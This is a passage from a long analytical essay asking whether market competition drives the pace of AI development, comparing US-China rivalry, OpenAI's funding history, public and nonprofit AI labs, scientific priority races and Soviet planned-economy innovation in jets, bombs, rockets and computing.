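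Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The two were expected to meet once more at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

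These are agreements to talk and to keep people in charge of weapons, and they don't limit how fast either country develops AI. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, has proposed a negotiated freeze on training and releasing new models until both countries can keep AI under control. Dario Amodei said at the same industry debate that any deal with China must have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that cheating wouldn't threaten a country's survival.

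Verification is difficult because the same model can write an advertisement or help plan an attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspectors would have to look into both military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead agree on ways to tell military AI from civilian AI. This might reduce the danger of war, but a country could comply and still develop AI at full speed.

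In another essay in the collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, even if those beliefs are wrong. China may not be racing now, but Rendall and colleagues fear that constant American talk of a race could persuade it to start, as can happen in an assurance game.

### The argument that most technologies are not races

Even a real Chinese effort would matter less if a country lost little by arriving second. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay from before GPT-5, points out that nobody changed the balance of power by getting electricity first. Thomas Edison got rich, and today every developed country has electricity. Cars and computers followed the same pattern, developing in many small steps that others had plenty of time to copy.

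The essay compares AI to stealth aircraft rather than nuclear weapons. A country without nuclear weapons had only ordinary bombs, but a country two years behind in AI still has AI that is only somewhat worse. That gap might decide the outcome of a badly timed war, but otherwise the country is free to catch up.

This argument weakens the case for national racing much more than the case for commercial racing. Edison, Karl Benz and Henry Ford made fortunes by being early, even though their countries gained no lasting power over others. If AI resembles these earlier technologies, rivalry between states is a weak explanation for its pace, though competition between companies remains a plausible one.

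The main reply is that AI may be able to improve itself. At 14 index points a year, a country that is six months behind trails by seven points. If AI research became ten times as fast and the country stayed six months behind, the gap would grow to 70 points, almost twice the distance from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. The leader might also use its better AI to extend its lead. Astral Codex Ten accepts that this would make AI a race but doubts that it will happen while computing power is scarce.

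The essay also argues that it is inconsistent to dismiss the danger of AI and still insist on the race. If AI is an ordinary technology, losing a few months to safety work does no great harm. If it can transform itself overnight, the first country to build it may not be able to control it, so safety matters even more than winning. This is a good objection to that position, but it is less effective against someone who expects rapid self-improvement and also thinks control will be easy.

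The essay overlooks an intermediate case, where a short lead can mean having an ability for a specific task that a rival lacks. In July, the best American models could take over a target in about half of the Chrome tests, while Kimi K3 couldn't in any, although it was only months behind. The rival will probably gain the ability soon, but an intelligence agency could do a lot with it in the meantime. This gives states a reason to care about being a few months ahead, though defenders can use the same months to repair their software.

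### Why four cases can't isolate the economic system

The United States has the most private competition at the frontier and the best models. It also has the most advanced chips, the deepest capital markets and many of the world's leading researchers. Any one of these could explain its lead. A comparison of four cases that differ in at least four ways can support almost any explanation.

Subtracting the effect of chips doesn't work well either. In Epoch AI's table, the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025 with roughly a sixteenth of the computing power used for GPT-5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. That is a gap of four doublings, so at 4.5 points per doubling, Kimi K2 Thinking should have been about 18 points behind. It came out three months after GPT-5 and was only five points behind.

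China's fierce competition could explain the other 13 points, since it forces developers to use their chips carefully. The scarcity of chips could also explain them, and it would have the same effect on a public laboratory. Or Moonshot may have learned from published research and from the answers of American models. Copying especially complicates the comparison because it makes China's pace depend partly on America's. If American developers slowed down, their Chinese followers might too, even if nothing had changed in China.

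The cases influence one another in other ways. Export controls deliberately handicap China, Gulf investors help fund AI development in the United States, and researchers trained in China work in California. A fair test of economic systems would need countries that developed AI separately with similar resources, and no such countries exist.

China is a poor example of an alternative to market competition. It has a ruling Communist Party and central plans, but its leading AI developers seek customers, undercut one another's prices and sell shares. Comparing China with the United States therefore mostly means comparing two kinds of market under very different governments. The United Arab Emirates comes closer to developing AI without a market, but its institutes learn from the same published research and buy chips from the same American company as developers elsewhere. Their progress therefore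 doesn't show how fast AI would advance if nobody anywhere were selling it.

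## Universities, charities and public laboratories compared with companies

OpenAI offers a closer comparison than any pair of countries, because many of the same people pursued the same goal there, first with donations and later with investors' money. Other charities, universities and governments have also built AI models, and scientists with nothing to sell have raced one another toward other goals.

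### OpenAI before it had investors

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity was almost certain to develop AI and that, if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which Internal Tech Emails reproduces in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and pay its staff what they might earn at a start-up. OpenAI opened as a charity that December.

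OpenAI began as a charity and was competing with other laboratories long before it had a product. Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Elon Musk as saying in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In emails that OpenAI (2024) published, he advised his co-founders to overestimate competitors rather than underestimate them. He also wanted a significant result within six to nine months, so that talented researchers would notice.

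The need for large sums came later. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, thought that ideas from the best people mattered more than big computer clusters. By June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. By then engineers had found ways to make hundreds of chips work on a single experiment. Before that, a rich laboratory could run more experiments than a university but not much larger ones. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI team had about 100,000.

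He asked for 5,000 GPUs, which would have cost less than $20 million in the first year. But he expected the bill to grow exponentially, and thought that building AGI might take nearly $10 billion of hardware. As a charity, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). In January 2018 Greg Brockman, also a co-founder, reported that the people he had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Both would support the same work, but investors could hope to get their money back. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm with capped returns for investors in March 2019, and Microsoft put in $1 billion that July.

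OpenAI chose which emails to publish in its defense against a lawsuit from Musk, but the two sides agree on the need for money. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* quotes a court filing in which Musk's lawyers wrote that the founders had begun to doubt in 2017 that donations could pay for AGI. The founders also had personal reasons to want a company. Brockman and Sutskever admitted in September 2017 that they had let the prospect of a financial return drive their decisions. A few months later, Brockman wrote that pay was almost the only reason OpenAI was losing people.

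OpenAI's early research did not depend on investors. It released GPT-1 in June 2018 and announced GPT-2 in February 2019, before its profit-making arm existed. But the computing for GPT-4 cost an estimated $79 million, more than half of what OpenAI's charity had raised, not counting salaries and failed experiments. With donations alone, OpenAI might well have developed the method behind these models but left Google to scale it up.

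In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on returns and turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation. The charity kept control and a stake of about a quarter. Part of a large investment by SoftBank had depended on the change. OpenAI therefore changed its legal form twice to get capital, but its founders had wanted to be first from the beginning. In July 2017 Brockman already treated the legal form as a means to an end. He planned for OpenAI to be a nonprofit until the end of that year, a company from 2018 and eventually a "government project", with question marks for the date.

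Investors' money can't explain all of OpenAI's progress after 2019, because chips, methods and rivals also changed in those years. In its early years as a charity, OpenAI was racing against a company, Google. Its urgency then is good evidence that people will race without customers of their own, but OpenAI might not have raced if Google had been a charity too.

### Money or motive

BLOOM, which more than 1,000 researchers trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022, was the best-known early attempt to build a large model in public. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) names it as a forerunner of the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle charity. The table compares three such models with company models from about the same time.

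| Model | Built by | Cost of computing | Compute relative to a frontier model | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, July 2022 | An international group of researchers | About €3 million | 15% of Google's PaLM | An open model in dozens of languages |
| Apertus, September 2025 | Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre | About $12 million | 10% of GPT-5 | An open model that respects data owners and covers over 1,800 languages |
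| Olmo 3, November 2025 | Ai2 | About $2.75 million | 2% of GPT-5 | A model that researchers can study at every stage |

The costs cover only the main training run, and the comparisons with GPT-5 rest on a speculative estimate of its compute. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports 56 days on 1,024 chips, at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The Apertus figure applies the same price to the six million chip-hours reported in *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). Preparation can take more chip-hours than training. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), Ai2 used another 4.9 million hours on slower chips in the American supercomputer Frontier to generate training data for the Olmo 3 series.

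Apertus used a tenth of GPT-5's compute, a gap of 3.3 doublings. At 4.5 points on Epoch's index per doubling, it would be expected to trail GPT-5 by 15 points, or about a year. But Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came within five points of GPT-5 with less compute than Apertus. Hernández-Cano and colleagues claim only that Apertus leads among fully open models, whose training data and code are public as well as their weights.

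The Apertus team's aims explain part of the difference, since a company that wanted to sell a coding assistant would have used the same chips very differently. The team left out documents whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, even when older crawlers had already collected them. About 40% of its training text was in languages other than English. It also dropped examples whose licences were too restrictive. That rule would tend to exclude answers copied from American models, and such answers may have helped Moonshot. After pretraining, the team trained Apertus on sample conversations and ranked answers, without the heavy reinforcement learning used for reasoning models.

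*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) traces the decision to start the Swiss project to the opening of Alps, a public supercomputer with about 11,000 suitable chips, and to a wish to keep control of an important technology. No competitor's launch prompted it, which fits the view that inputs such as computing power set the pace. In *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) report that preparing the text tied up storage that other scientists needed, and that internet providers raised alerts because the project's web crawling looked like a cyberattack. The supercomputing centre temporarily gave the project extra processors to meet release deadlines, so even a team without paying customers faced some time pressure.

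Ai2 has little money by commercial standards. It leads a $152 million project with Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation, and Anthropic spent that much on computing about every three days in the first half of 2026. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reports that Ai2's main backer, a foundation with $3.1 billion, prefers practical uses of AI to costly frontier models. All of the foundation's money would have covered Anthropic's computing for about nine weeks. Bill Hilf of Ai2 said it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", according to GeekWire. He said the board had to weigh whether keeping pace was the best use of donations.

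Hilf's remark shows why money and motive are hard to separate. A company's board can justify spending billions by pointing to future revenue, while a charity's board has to weigh a frontier model against all other uses of the money. The charity may also lose the people who most want to work at the frontier. Ali Farhadi, Ai2's former chief executive, and Hanna Hajishirzi, who led its Olmo work, joined Microsoft's superintelligence team in March 2026.

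Ai2's own models in 2026 were small. Olmo Hybrid, released in March, has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), a tenth as many as Apertus. The research agent in Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from December, has 4 billion. In October, Ai2 described its mission as "building AI research artifacts anyone can study and extend", which doesn't require the best model. A researcher who had worked on Olmo wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the models had been influential although they were far from the frontier, even among models of their size.

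Lack of money is enough to explain why none of these developers reached the frontier. They also got less capability from each unit of compute than Moonshot did, partly because they lacked the motive to maximize capability. If a government gave Ai2 as many chips as OpenAI has, Ai2 would probably close much of the gap, but only if it also changed its goals.

### Scientists racing for credit

Most university scientists don't sell their discoveries, but they badly want to publish them first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied how this affects structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit these structures in a public database, which scores how well each one fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein rated how promising each protein was by predicting its citations from facts scientists could know before they started work on it.

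Highly promising proteins (90th percentile) were 60% more likely than unpromising ones (10th percentile) to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists also finished their structures more than two months sooner, when the typical time from collecting the data to depositing the structure was 1.8 years. The quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Promising proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein compared these scientists with publicly funded consortia that aimed to cover as many types of protein as possible. The consortia published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, and so had less to lose by coming second. They took slightly longer over promising proteins, and the quality of their work fell less. From the difference between the groups, Hill and Stein estimate that competition shortened work on the most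 promising proteins by over four months, or 20%, and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They also ran an experiment in which scientists from several fields expected to work faster and do fewer checks on imagined projects that were described as more competitive.

The consortia were still faster overall, depositing a structure an average of 0.6 years after collecting the data, compared with 1.7 years for other scientists. They worked on somewhat simpler proteins, but they also rarely stopped to write a paper, whereas other scientists usually waited until they had a draft ready to submit. Wanting credit therefore made scientists work faster on the most promising proteins, but it also delayed the release of their data.

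Rushing was also expensive, because other teams later repeated much of the poor work at about $120,000 a structure. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. The penalty for losing a race was modest by comparison, because losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though they received less attention (Hill and Stein, 2023, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*).

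AI developers who give their work away may face similar pressure. In *Racing to Release*, Liu, Kang and Yang (2026) applied Hill and Stein's ideas to Hugging Face, where people adapt popular free models and share the results. They examined 66,935 adaptations of 805 models from 2024. With downloads held constant, an adaptation released a month later had about 3% fewer likes. One with twice as many competitors in the same week had 4% to 5% fewer.

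These results show at most that the site's users reward early releases. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether developers hurried or their models got worse. They also counted likes on a single day in February 2026, so later adaptations had less time to collect them. Their broader point, that openness does not remove competition, is still plausible, because releasing a free model can bring a developer attention that leads to a job.

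### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project moved extremely fast without a market. The army took charge in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 120,000 people at its peak. DuPont, the chemical company that built the plutonium production reactors, asked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

The government sped up the work by funding several methods at once. It built plants for three ways of enriching uranium while also producing plutonium, because nobody knew which method would work. A single AI laboratory might likewise keep trying different methods without pressure from a competitor, provided its funder cared more about saving time than avoiding waste.

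Fear of a German bomb started the Manhattan Project, but the work did not slow down when that fear ended. In late 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German effort was far behind, and Germany surrendered the following May. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because the original reason for the project no longer applied. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, said in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after the German surrender.

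The war with Japan was still going on, and American leaders were already thinking about the Soviet Union, which would hurry to catch up with its own bomb project. The scientists also wanted to see whether the bomb would work. An organisation can evidently keep racing after the rival it feared has dropped out, because it finds new reasons or because its people want to finish. The same could happen in AI if American developers sped up because they feared China and then learned that China wasn't racing.

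### The genome race

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a public effort to read all of human DNA by 2005, at a cost of about $3 billion. Its laboratories limited competition with one another by dividing up the chromosomes. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon called Celera, that planned to do the same in three years for about a tenth of the cost.

The public project responded quickly. Within days the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, roughly doubled its funding for the work. That autumn the project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and added a rough draft, due in 2001 and later moved up to spring 2000. Both sides announced drafts in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003.

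The new timetable cut the remaining work from about seven years to five. Celera probably deserves much of the credit, but the public project might have brought its date forward anyway, because a faster sequencing machine arrived at the same time. Celera's parent company made the machine and sold it to both sides. Some of the apparent speed also came from announcing a draft that covered only about 90% of the genome and had many gaps, which took almost three more years to fill. Celera's speed is also a poor measure of what a company could do alone, because Celera used data that the public project released every day.

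The public scientists had no sales to lose, but they wanted credit and feared that a company would patent human genes or charge for access to them, so they tried to publish first. Similarly, OpenAI's founders hoped to keep AGI out of Google's hands by building it themselves. A public laboratory with generous aims may race even harder than one that wants only money, because its scientists believe that losing would hurt everyone.

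### When rivalry disappears

The protein consortia came closest to removing rivalry. Their funders wanted many different structures, so a group that came second on one protein could move on to another. The Human Genome Project reduced rivalry by dividing up the chromosomes, which worked until a competitor arrived that had not agreed to the division. In both cases, researchers' rewards depended less on finishing first. Public money alone did not have this effect, since university laboratories also receive a great deal of it and still compete to be first.

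Under other arrangements, people have mostly still competed, but for different rewards. University scientists competed for credit, developers on Hugging Face compete for attention, and the Manhattan Project at first sought security from Germany. The Apertus team and Ai2 have largely stopped competing at the frontier, but they still compete to have the best fully open model. They also depend on governments that have rivals. Ai2 has promised that its project with Nvidia and the National Science Foundation will "help ensure America's leadership in AI".

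Frontier AI would be harder to divide among laboratories than proteins or chromosomes. A better general-purpose model is better at programming, biology and many other things at once, so laboratories can't easily avoid competing by choosing different subjects. A government could still pay a public AI laboratory for reliable or well-understood models instead of the most capable ones. But while companies or other countries kept building more capable models, that government would be under constant pressure to ask why its laboratory was behind.

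## How planned economies developed new technology

Public laboratories in the United States and Europe have always worked alongside companies, so the Soviet Union is a fuller test of whether fast technical progress requires competition between sellers. From the late 1920s until shortly before the Soviet collapse in 1991, the state owned nearly all industry, ministries told factories what to make, and nobody could start a competing firm. Progress was slow in most civilian industries but surprisingly quick in some military ones, which suggests that such competition isn't always necessary.

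### Why factory managers avoided new methods

The economist Joseph Berliner explained much of Soviet industry's slowness to adopt new technology in *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976). A factory manager earned a bonus for meeting an output target, and a new process put the target at risk. Production had to stop while workers installed new machines and learned to use them, and the process might need a part that no supplier had planned to make. If the process worked, planners raised the factory's target to match what it could now produce.

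Suppose a factory meets its target of 1,000 tractors a year, and new machines would let it make 1,300. Installing them loses a month's output, or about 80 tractors, so the manager misses the target and gets no bonus that year. The next year's target is raised to 1,300, so even if the factory meets it, the manager earns only the same bonus as before.

Soviet managers were under heavy pressure to deliver this month's output, but their customers couldn't punish them for selling an old design, because goods were usually scarce and there was seldom another seller. Weapons factories also preferred long, undisturbed production runs, as Harrison (2004) notes in *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions*.

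From the 1960s, Soviet leaders tried to fix this by letting enterprises keep more of what they gained from improvements. Harrison argues that the reforms failed because rulers who stand above the law can't make a binding promise not to take the gains, so managers put their effort into negotiating the next year's terms instead of making improvements.

### Kornai's list of innovations

In 2010 the Hungarian economist János Kornai reviewed which economic system had introduced each of the revolutionary new products of the past century. Capitalist economies had introduced every one meant for civilian use. He concluded that planned economies had, at most, developed new military products.

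Kornai attributed much of the innovation under capitalism to rivalry and free entry. Anyone can try out an idea if one investor agrees to fund it, even after twenty others have refused. Most attempts fail, but a successful one can make its founder rich and force other sellers to respond. A Soviet engineer with a new idea needed approval from a ministry that had little to gain from granting it.

His way of counting favours capitalism. He leaves out weapons and spacecraft, where the Soviet Union put many of its best people. He also credits whoever first brought a product to market, even when a government had paid for the early research. Two Soviet physicists, Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov, shared the 1964 Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser, but Western companies developed most of the laser products that people use. A list of products therefore exaggerates the gap in what scientists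 knew how to do, and that knowledge is a closer measure of the pace of development at a frontier.

The capitalist countries were also richer and had more scientists, but this can't explain such a lopsided result. If planned economies had even a tenth of the world's capacity for civilian invention, a list of 50 products should include about five of theirs.

### Bad projects that nobody could stop

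Kornai had earlier introduced the idea of the soft budget constraint, the expectation that the state will refinance a failing enterprise instead of closing it. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, explain why even a sensible planner would keep paying. Suppose a project has used up $40 million and needs another $40 million to finish, after which it should bring in $60 million. Nobody who knew the full cost of $80 million would have started it. But once the first $40 million is gone, spending another $40 million to get $60 million is worthwhile. The engineers foresee that the planner will fund the rest, so they have no reason to stop when they discover that their project is a bad one.

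Private investors face the same temptation, but in this theory having more than one investor protects them. An investor who runs short of money has to bring in a second, who can't see how carefully the first has supervised the project and will want a share of the proceeds. Because the first investor expects to give up that share, it has less reason to supervise carefully. This makes the project less likely to succeed, so the second investor refuses to fund it. Engineers who know that no more money is coming abandon bad projects early.

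On this account, making state factories compete for customers would not have been enough, because they would still have had a single source of money to rescue them.

*Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (Qian and Xu, 1998) argues that a planner who can't stop bad research projects later will try to keep them out at the start, using committees and expert reviews. The reviews delay every project and reject some good ones.

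In an invented example, ministries or investors receive 100 proposals, half of them good. Each needs $10 million for research and $30 million for development. A good project then brings in $60 million on average, a profit of $20 million. A bad one needs another $40 million and loses $20 million if completed. A market investor loses only $10 million on a bad project, because the engineers quit once the research reveals the problem. The planner funds bad projects to completion, so it would make no profit from funding all 100 proposals.

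Now suppose experts review the proposals first. In a predictable field, they reject 90% of the bad projects and 10% of the good ones. In an uncertain field, they reject 60% of the bad ones and 40% of the good ones. The table leaves out the cost of the reviews and of the delay.

| | Market investors | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable field | Review first, start 45 good projects, gain $850 million | Review first, start 45 good projects, gain $800 million |
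| Uncertain field | Skip the review, start 50 good projects at once, gain $500 million | Review first, start 30 good projects after a delay, gain $200 million |

The planner and the market investors do almost equally well in the predictable field. In the uncertain field, the market investors do better because they find out which projects are good by trying them, which the planner can't afford to do. The difference is largest when the research stage is cheap. If research cost $18 million of the first $40 million, a market investor who tried a bad project and quit would lose almost as much as the planner loses by finishing it.

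Qian and Xu use this to explain why planned economies did badly in computing but not in nuclear technology or aerospace. Maskin and Xu add that the physics behind aerospace was well understood from the start, while computer science was still new when Soviet engineers built their first machines.

Soft budget constraints also exist under capitalism. Maskin and Xu mention the American government's rescue of failing savings banks. A large company that funds its own laboratory is in much the same position as the planner. *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm* finds that drug companies that had more research alliances with small independent firms invented more new kinds of drug. The theory predicts this, though inventive companies may also attract more partners.

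### Rival designers under Stalin

The Soviet search for new aircraft engines is a harder test of planning, because the state ran it and the outcome was uncertain. Jet engines were well understood in theory, but in the 1930s nobody knew whether one could work in practice. A German jet flew in secret in 1939, and in June 1940 the US National Academy of Sciences still declared jet engines infeasible.

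Soviet officials pursued many possibilities rather than screening them down to a few. In *The Market for Inventions*, Harrison counts about 30 major projects between 1932 and 1946, with 13 on jet engines, 10 on steam turbines and 7 on rockets. He worked from the plans and reports of Soviet ministries, which include the failures that memoirs tend to leave out.

Designers initiated new projects, and they knew far more than the officials who funded them. They competed for money from the army and several ministries, and if one official refused, they tried another. Arkhip Liul'ka, who built the first Soviet turbojet, took his idea from an institute in Kharkov to the defence industry minister and then, in March 1939, to the prime minister. He got proper funding at the end of that year. When Germany invaded in 1941, officials shelved his engine in favour of a rocket fighter. In May 1942 he successfully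 appealed to Stalin to let him go back to work.

Designers also used foreign rivals to get money. In May 1931 the head of a Leningrad laboratory sent the Red Army a survey of rocket research in Germany and the United States. When there was no news from abroad, designers argued that foreign countries must be working in secret, which was true of Germany. But when the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev toured American factories in 1935, he saw no military rockets because, as Harrison puts it, the Americans had nothing to show or hide. From Moscow, secret research and no research looked the same. In every country, the belief that others were making an equal effort helped keep jet research going.

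The officials' difficulty in stopping projects partly fits the theory of the soft budget constraint. In 1939 the armed forces went back on commitments to fund ammunition research, including 40 million of the 52.5 million rubles the army had agreed to pay. The ministry protested, and at least two of the projects that lost their funding soon resumed. But officials did close other projects, including steam-turbine research, which they ended in 1939 after about 16 project-years of work. Harrison (2003) considers that decision timely despite the money already spent.

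Soviet authorities could also punish failure with arrest, which no investor can do. During Stalin's purges, the secret police arrested many leading designers, including Sergei Korolev, who was sentenced to ten years' forced labour in 1938 and later led the Soviet space programme. Harrison argues that this threat to individuals partly made up for the weak financial threat to their organisations. Rivals also used it against each other. The head of one rocket bureau sent Stalin slanderous allegations about the director of a larger institute, whom the police arrested that autumn. Two years later the bureau head's own staff turned on him, and he went to prison too.

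Competition for state funds was at least as fierce as competition for customers, but it did not make the Soviet Union the leader in jet engines. By 1945 Liul'ka was roughly where Frank Whittle, the British inventor, had been in 1939. A lack of money was part of the reason. Harrison estimates that all Soviet research on jet and rocket aircraft in the 1930s and 1940s cost at most $10 million, while Germany spent about $200 million on developing the V-1 flying bomb alone.

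Progress was much faster once other countries had shown what worked. Between 1944 and 1946 Stalin's government replaced its loose control of designers with detailed orders. The 1947 plan for experimental engines listed 48 projects, each with a government decree, technical targets and a deadline. Soviet engineers copied two German engines, and in 1946 Britain agreed to sell the Soviet Union 55 of its own. By 1948 Soviet engineers had fitted one of the British types to the MiG-15, which became one of the best fighters of its time. Qian and Xu's model predicts this pattern, because a planner loses little by giving orders when the right answer is known.

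### The bomb and the space race

The Soviet atomic bomb also began with scientists, not planners. According to an anecdote Harrison repeats, the director of a Leningrad physics institute hid his young nuclear researchers behind a door marked "Stockroom" so that Communist Party inspectors would walk past. In 1942 another physicist, Georgy Flerov, wrote to Stalin that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly inferred from this that the Americans were secretly building a bomb.

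Stalin gave the atomic bomb project the highest priority only after the Americans bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb four years later, which was extraordinarily fast for a country ruined by war. But they were catching up with the Manhattan Project, which had taken about three years to build the first bomb. They already knew that a bomb was possible, and spies had given them the American design.

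The Soviet Union led in rocketry. It began with captured German missiles, but tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957, launched the first satellite that October and put the first person in orbit in April 1961. The Soviet and American governments paid for the space race, and neither was trying to win customers.

Rivalry inside a planned economy could also hinder development, as the later race to the Moon shows. Korolev and another chief designer, Vladimir Chelomei, led competing lunar projects for years, while in the United States a single government agency was in charge. The leading Soviet engine designer refused to build the engines Korolev wanted, and Korolev's Moon rocket failed in all four of its launches.

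### Copying IBM

Computing is the closest of these cases to AI. Computers, like AI models, are useful in almost every industry, and their makers learn a great deal from having many users.

The Soviet Union was much better at designing computers than at making them in quantity. Sergei Lebedev's small group near Kyiv had a computer working by 1951, only a few years after the first ones in Britain and the United States. Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, part history and part memoir, describes many original designs from the following decades. But the country made 355 of Lebedev's best-known machine, the BESM-6, between 1968 and 1987, according to *The Rise and Fall of the Soviet Computer Industry*, an online post. Different ministries also built machines that could not run each other's programs.

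In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same software. Soviet planners decided to copy it, though sources differ on when. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that the official history gives December 1969, but that a senior official of the Academy of Sciences had leaked the plan at least five years earlier. Cappiello places the decision in 1967, when the Communist Party resolved to take advanced technology from the West rather than keep struggling to mass-produce the country's own. According to the CIA, the Soviet Union announced the project in 1967, and five of its allies joined in 1969.

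Soviet engineers had practical reasons to copy IBM's System/360. An essay at the Russian Virtual Computer Museum maintains that they already knew nearly everything in its design. The exception was the eight-bit byte, the unit in which the System/360 stored text. Without it, Soviet machines could not easily exchange data with the IBM computers that already dominated the world. Copying could also give the Soviet Union access to a huge stock of software that it could not quickly write itself.

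Soviet computers were already falling further behind before the copying began, and Soviet leaders acknowledged in 1967 that their earlier attempts to close the gap had failed. People who regret the decision to copy IBM's System/360 say that it killed original work and guaranteed that Soviet machines would always be years behind. The first models went into production in the early 1970s, when IBM had already announced the System/360's successor. In terms of Qian and Xu's model, copying got round the planner's problem because IBM's customers had already shown which design was good, so a Soviet committee didn't have to guess.

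It was a poor long-term solution. Chan (2015) reports that in 1986 the United States had about 1.3 million mainframes and minicomputers and the Soviet Union had only 10,000, and that by the late 1980s the Soviet Union was 20 years behind. The number of machines partly reflects wealth and demand. The 20-year lag is better evidence of slow development, though it is based on comparing the computers that particular groups of scientists used.

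### The network that never opened

Soviet scientists tried repeatedly between 1959 and 1989 to build a nationwide computer network. The best-known plan, by the Kyiv computer scientist Viktor Glushkov, would have collected data from factories across the country and used it to run the economy. It had famous supporters and an obvious purpose in a planned economy, but never got the money it needed. ARPANET, the American network from which the internet grew, started in 1969.

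*InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) traces how Party and government agencies debated and revised proposals for a nationwide Soviet computer network. Gerovitch treats the proposals as political as well as technical, because a network that gave planners accurate information would also have changed who held power. Ministries that could hide their spare capacity had good reason to prefer the existing system.

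In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters argues that the Americans succeeded in computer networking through well-managed state subsidies and collaboration, while uncontrolled competition between institutions caused the Soviet plans to fail. This reverses the usual story about the Cold War. A Times Higher Education review of the book also points to the Soviet network's rigid, centrally directed design, almost the opposite of the flexible American one.

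These accounts are compatible, since a plan to control everything from the centre was likely to provoke a fight among the ministries. Peters's argument in particular counts against the view that rivalry always speeds up technology. The Soviet institutions competed hard, but each could gain more by blocking the project than by finishing it first. ARPANET is an imperfect comparison, though, because it only had to connect research computers, which is far easier than reorganising an economy.

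### Catching up and leading

Planned economies developed technology best when their leaders badly wanted it, the goal was clear and a foreign country had already shown that it was possible. The atomic bomb, the MiG-15 and the copy of IBM's System/360 all met these conditions, although the computers came late. Planned economies could also lead, as they did in rocketry, but this was rare, especially outside the military.

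It is hard to say how much of this was due to planning. Harrison notes that the Soviet economy of the 1930s was about as large as Britain's or Germany's, but much less developed in science and industry. A poor country with a market economy would also have struggled to lead in computers. The favoured military projects got scarce materials and skilled people first, which left less for everyone else. Their speed shows how fast a planned economy could carry out a few projects at a time. This limit matters less for AI than for consumer goods, because a government could build frontier models with only one or two large projects.

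Soviet secrecy kept military discoveries away from civilian factories, so the country got less from its research than a more open one would have. It also hid failures from later historians, which makes Soviet military technology look more successful than it was.

Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc for most of the Cold War, and computers were among their main concerns. The restrictions surely widened the technology gap. But *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study of Soviet technology and export controls, argues that a country's ability to absorb imported technology, spread it beyond a few showcase sites and build on it matters most in the long run. Export restrictions did not stop Soviet industry from spreading its own inventions, but it often failed to do so.

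Foreign competition is the hardest influence to remove. Soviet planners learned from abroad which technologies worked, and they hurried largely because they feared foreign armies. Without capitalist rivals, a planned economy would have had less to fear from abroad but also nobody to copy.

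## Would the same pressure arise under another economic system?

The Soviet Union abolished competition between sellers but still competed militarily with other countries. People who blame capitalism for the speed of AI development therefore have to explain what a different economy would change. They usually use "capitalism" to mean an economy in which private owners invest for profit and firms that can't sell their products have to close.

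### Marx on competition

Karl Marx gave the classic version of the argument in *Capital* in 1867. He was explaining why British factory owners worked people, including children, until their health failed, and he thought the owners' characters had little to do with it. In a passage quoted by the website In Defence of Marxism, he wrote that under free competition the laws of capitalist production confront each capitalist "as a coercive force external to him". An owner who cut the working day from 12 hours to 10 would get less cloth from the same machines, and owners who kept the longer day could undersell him.

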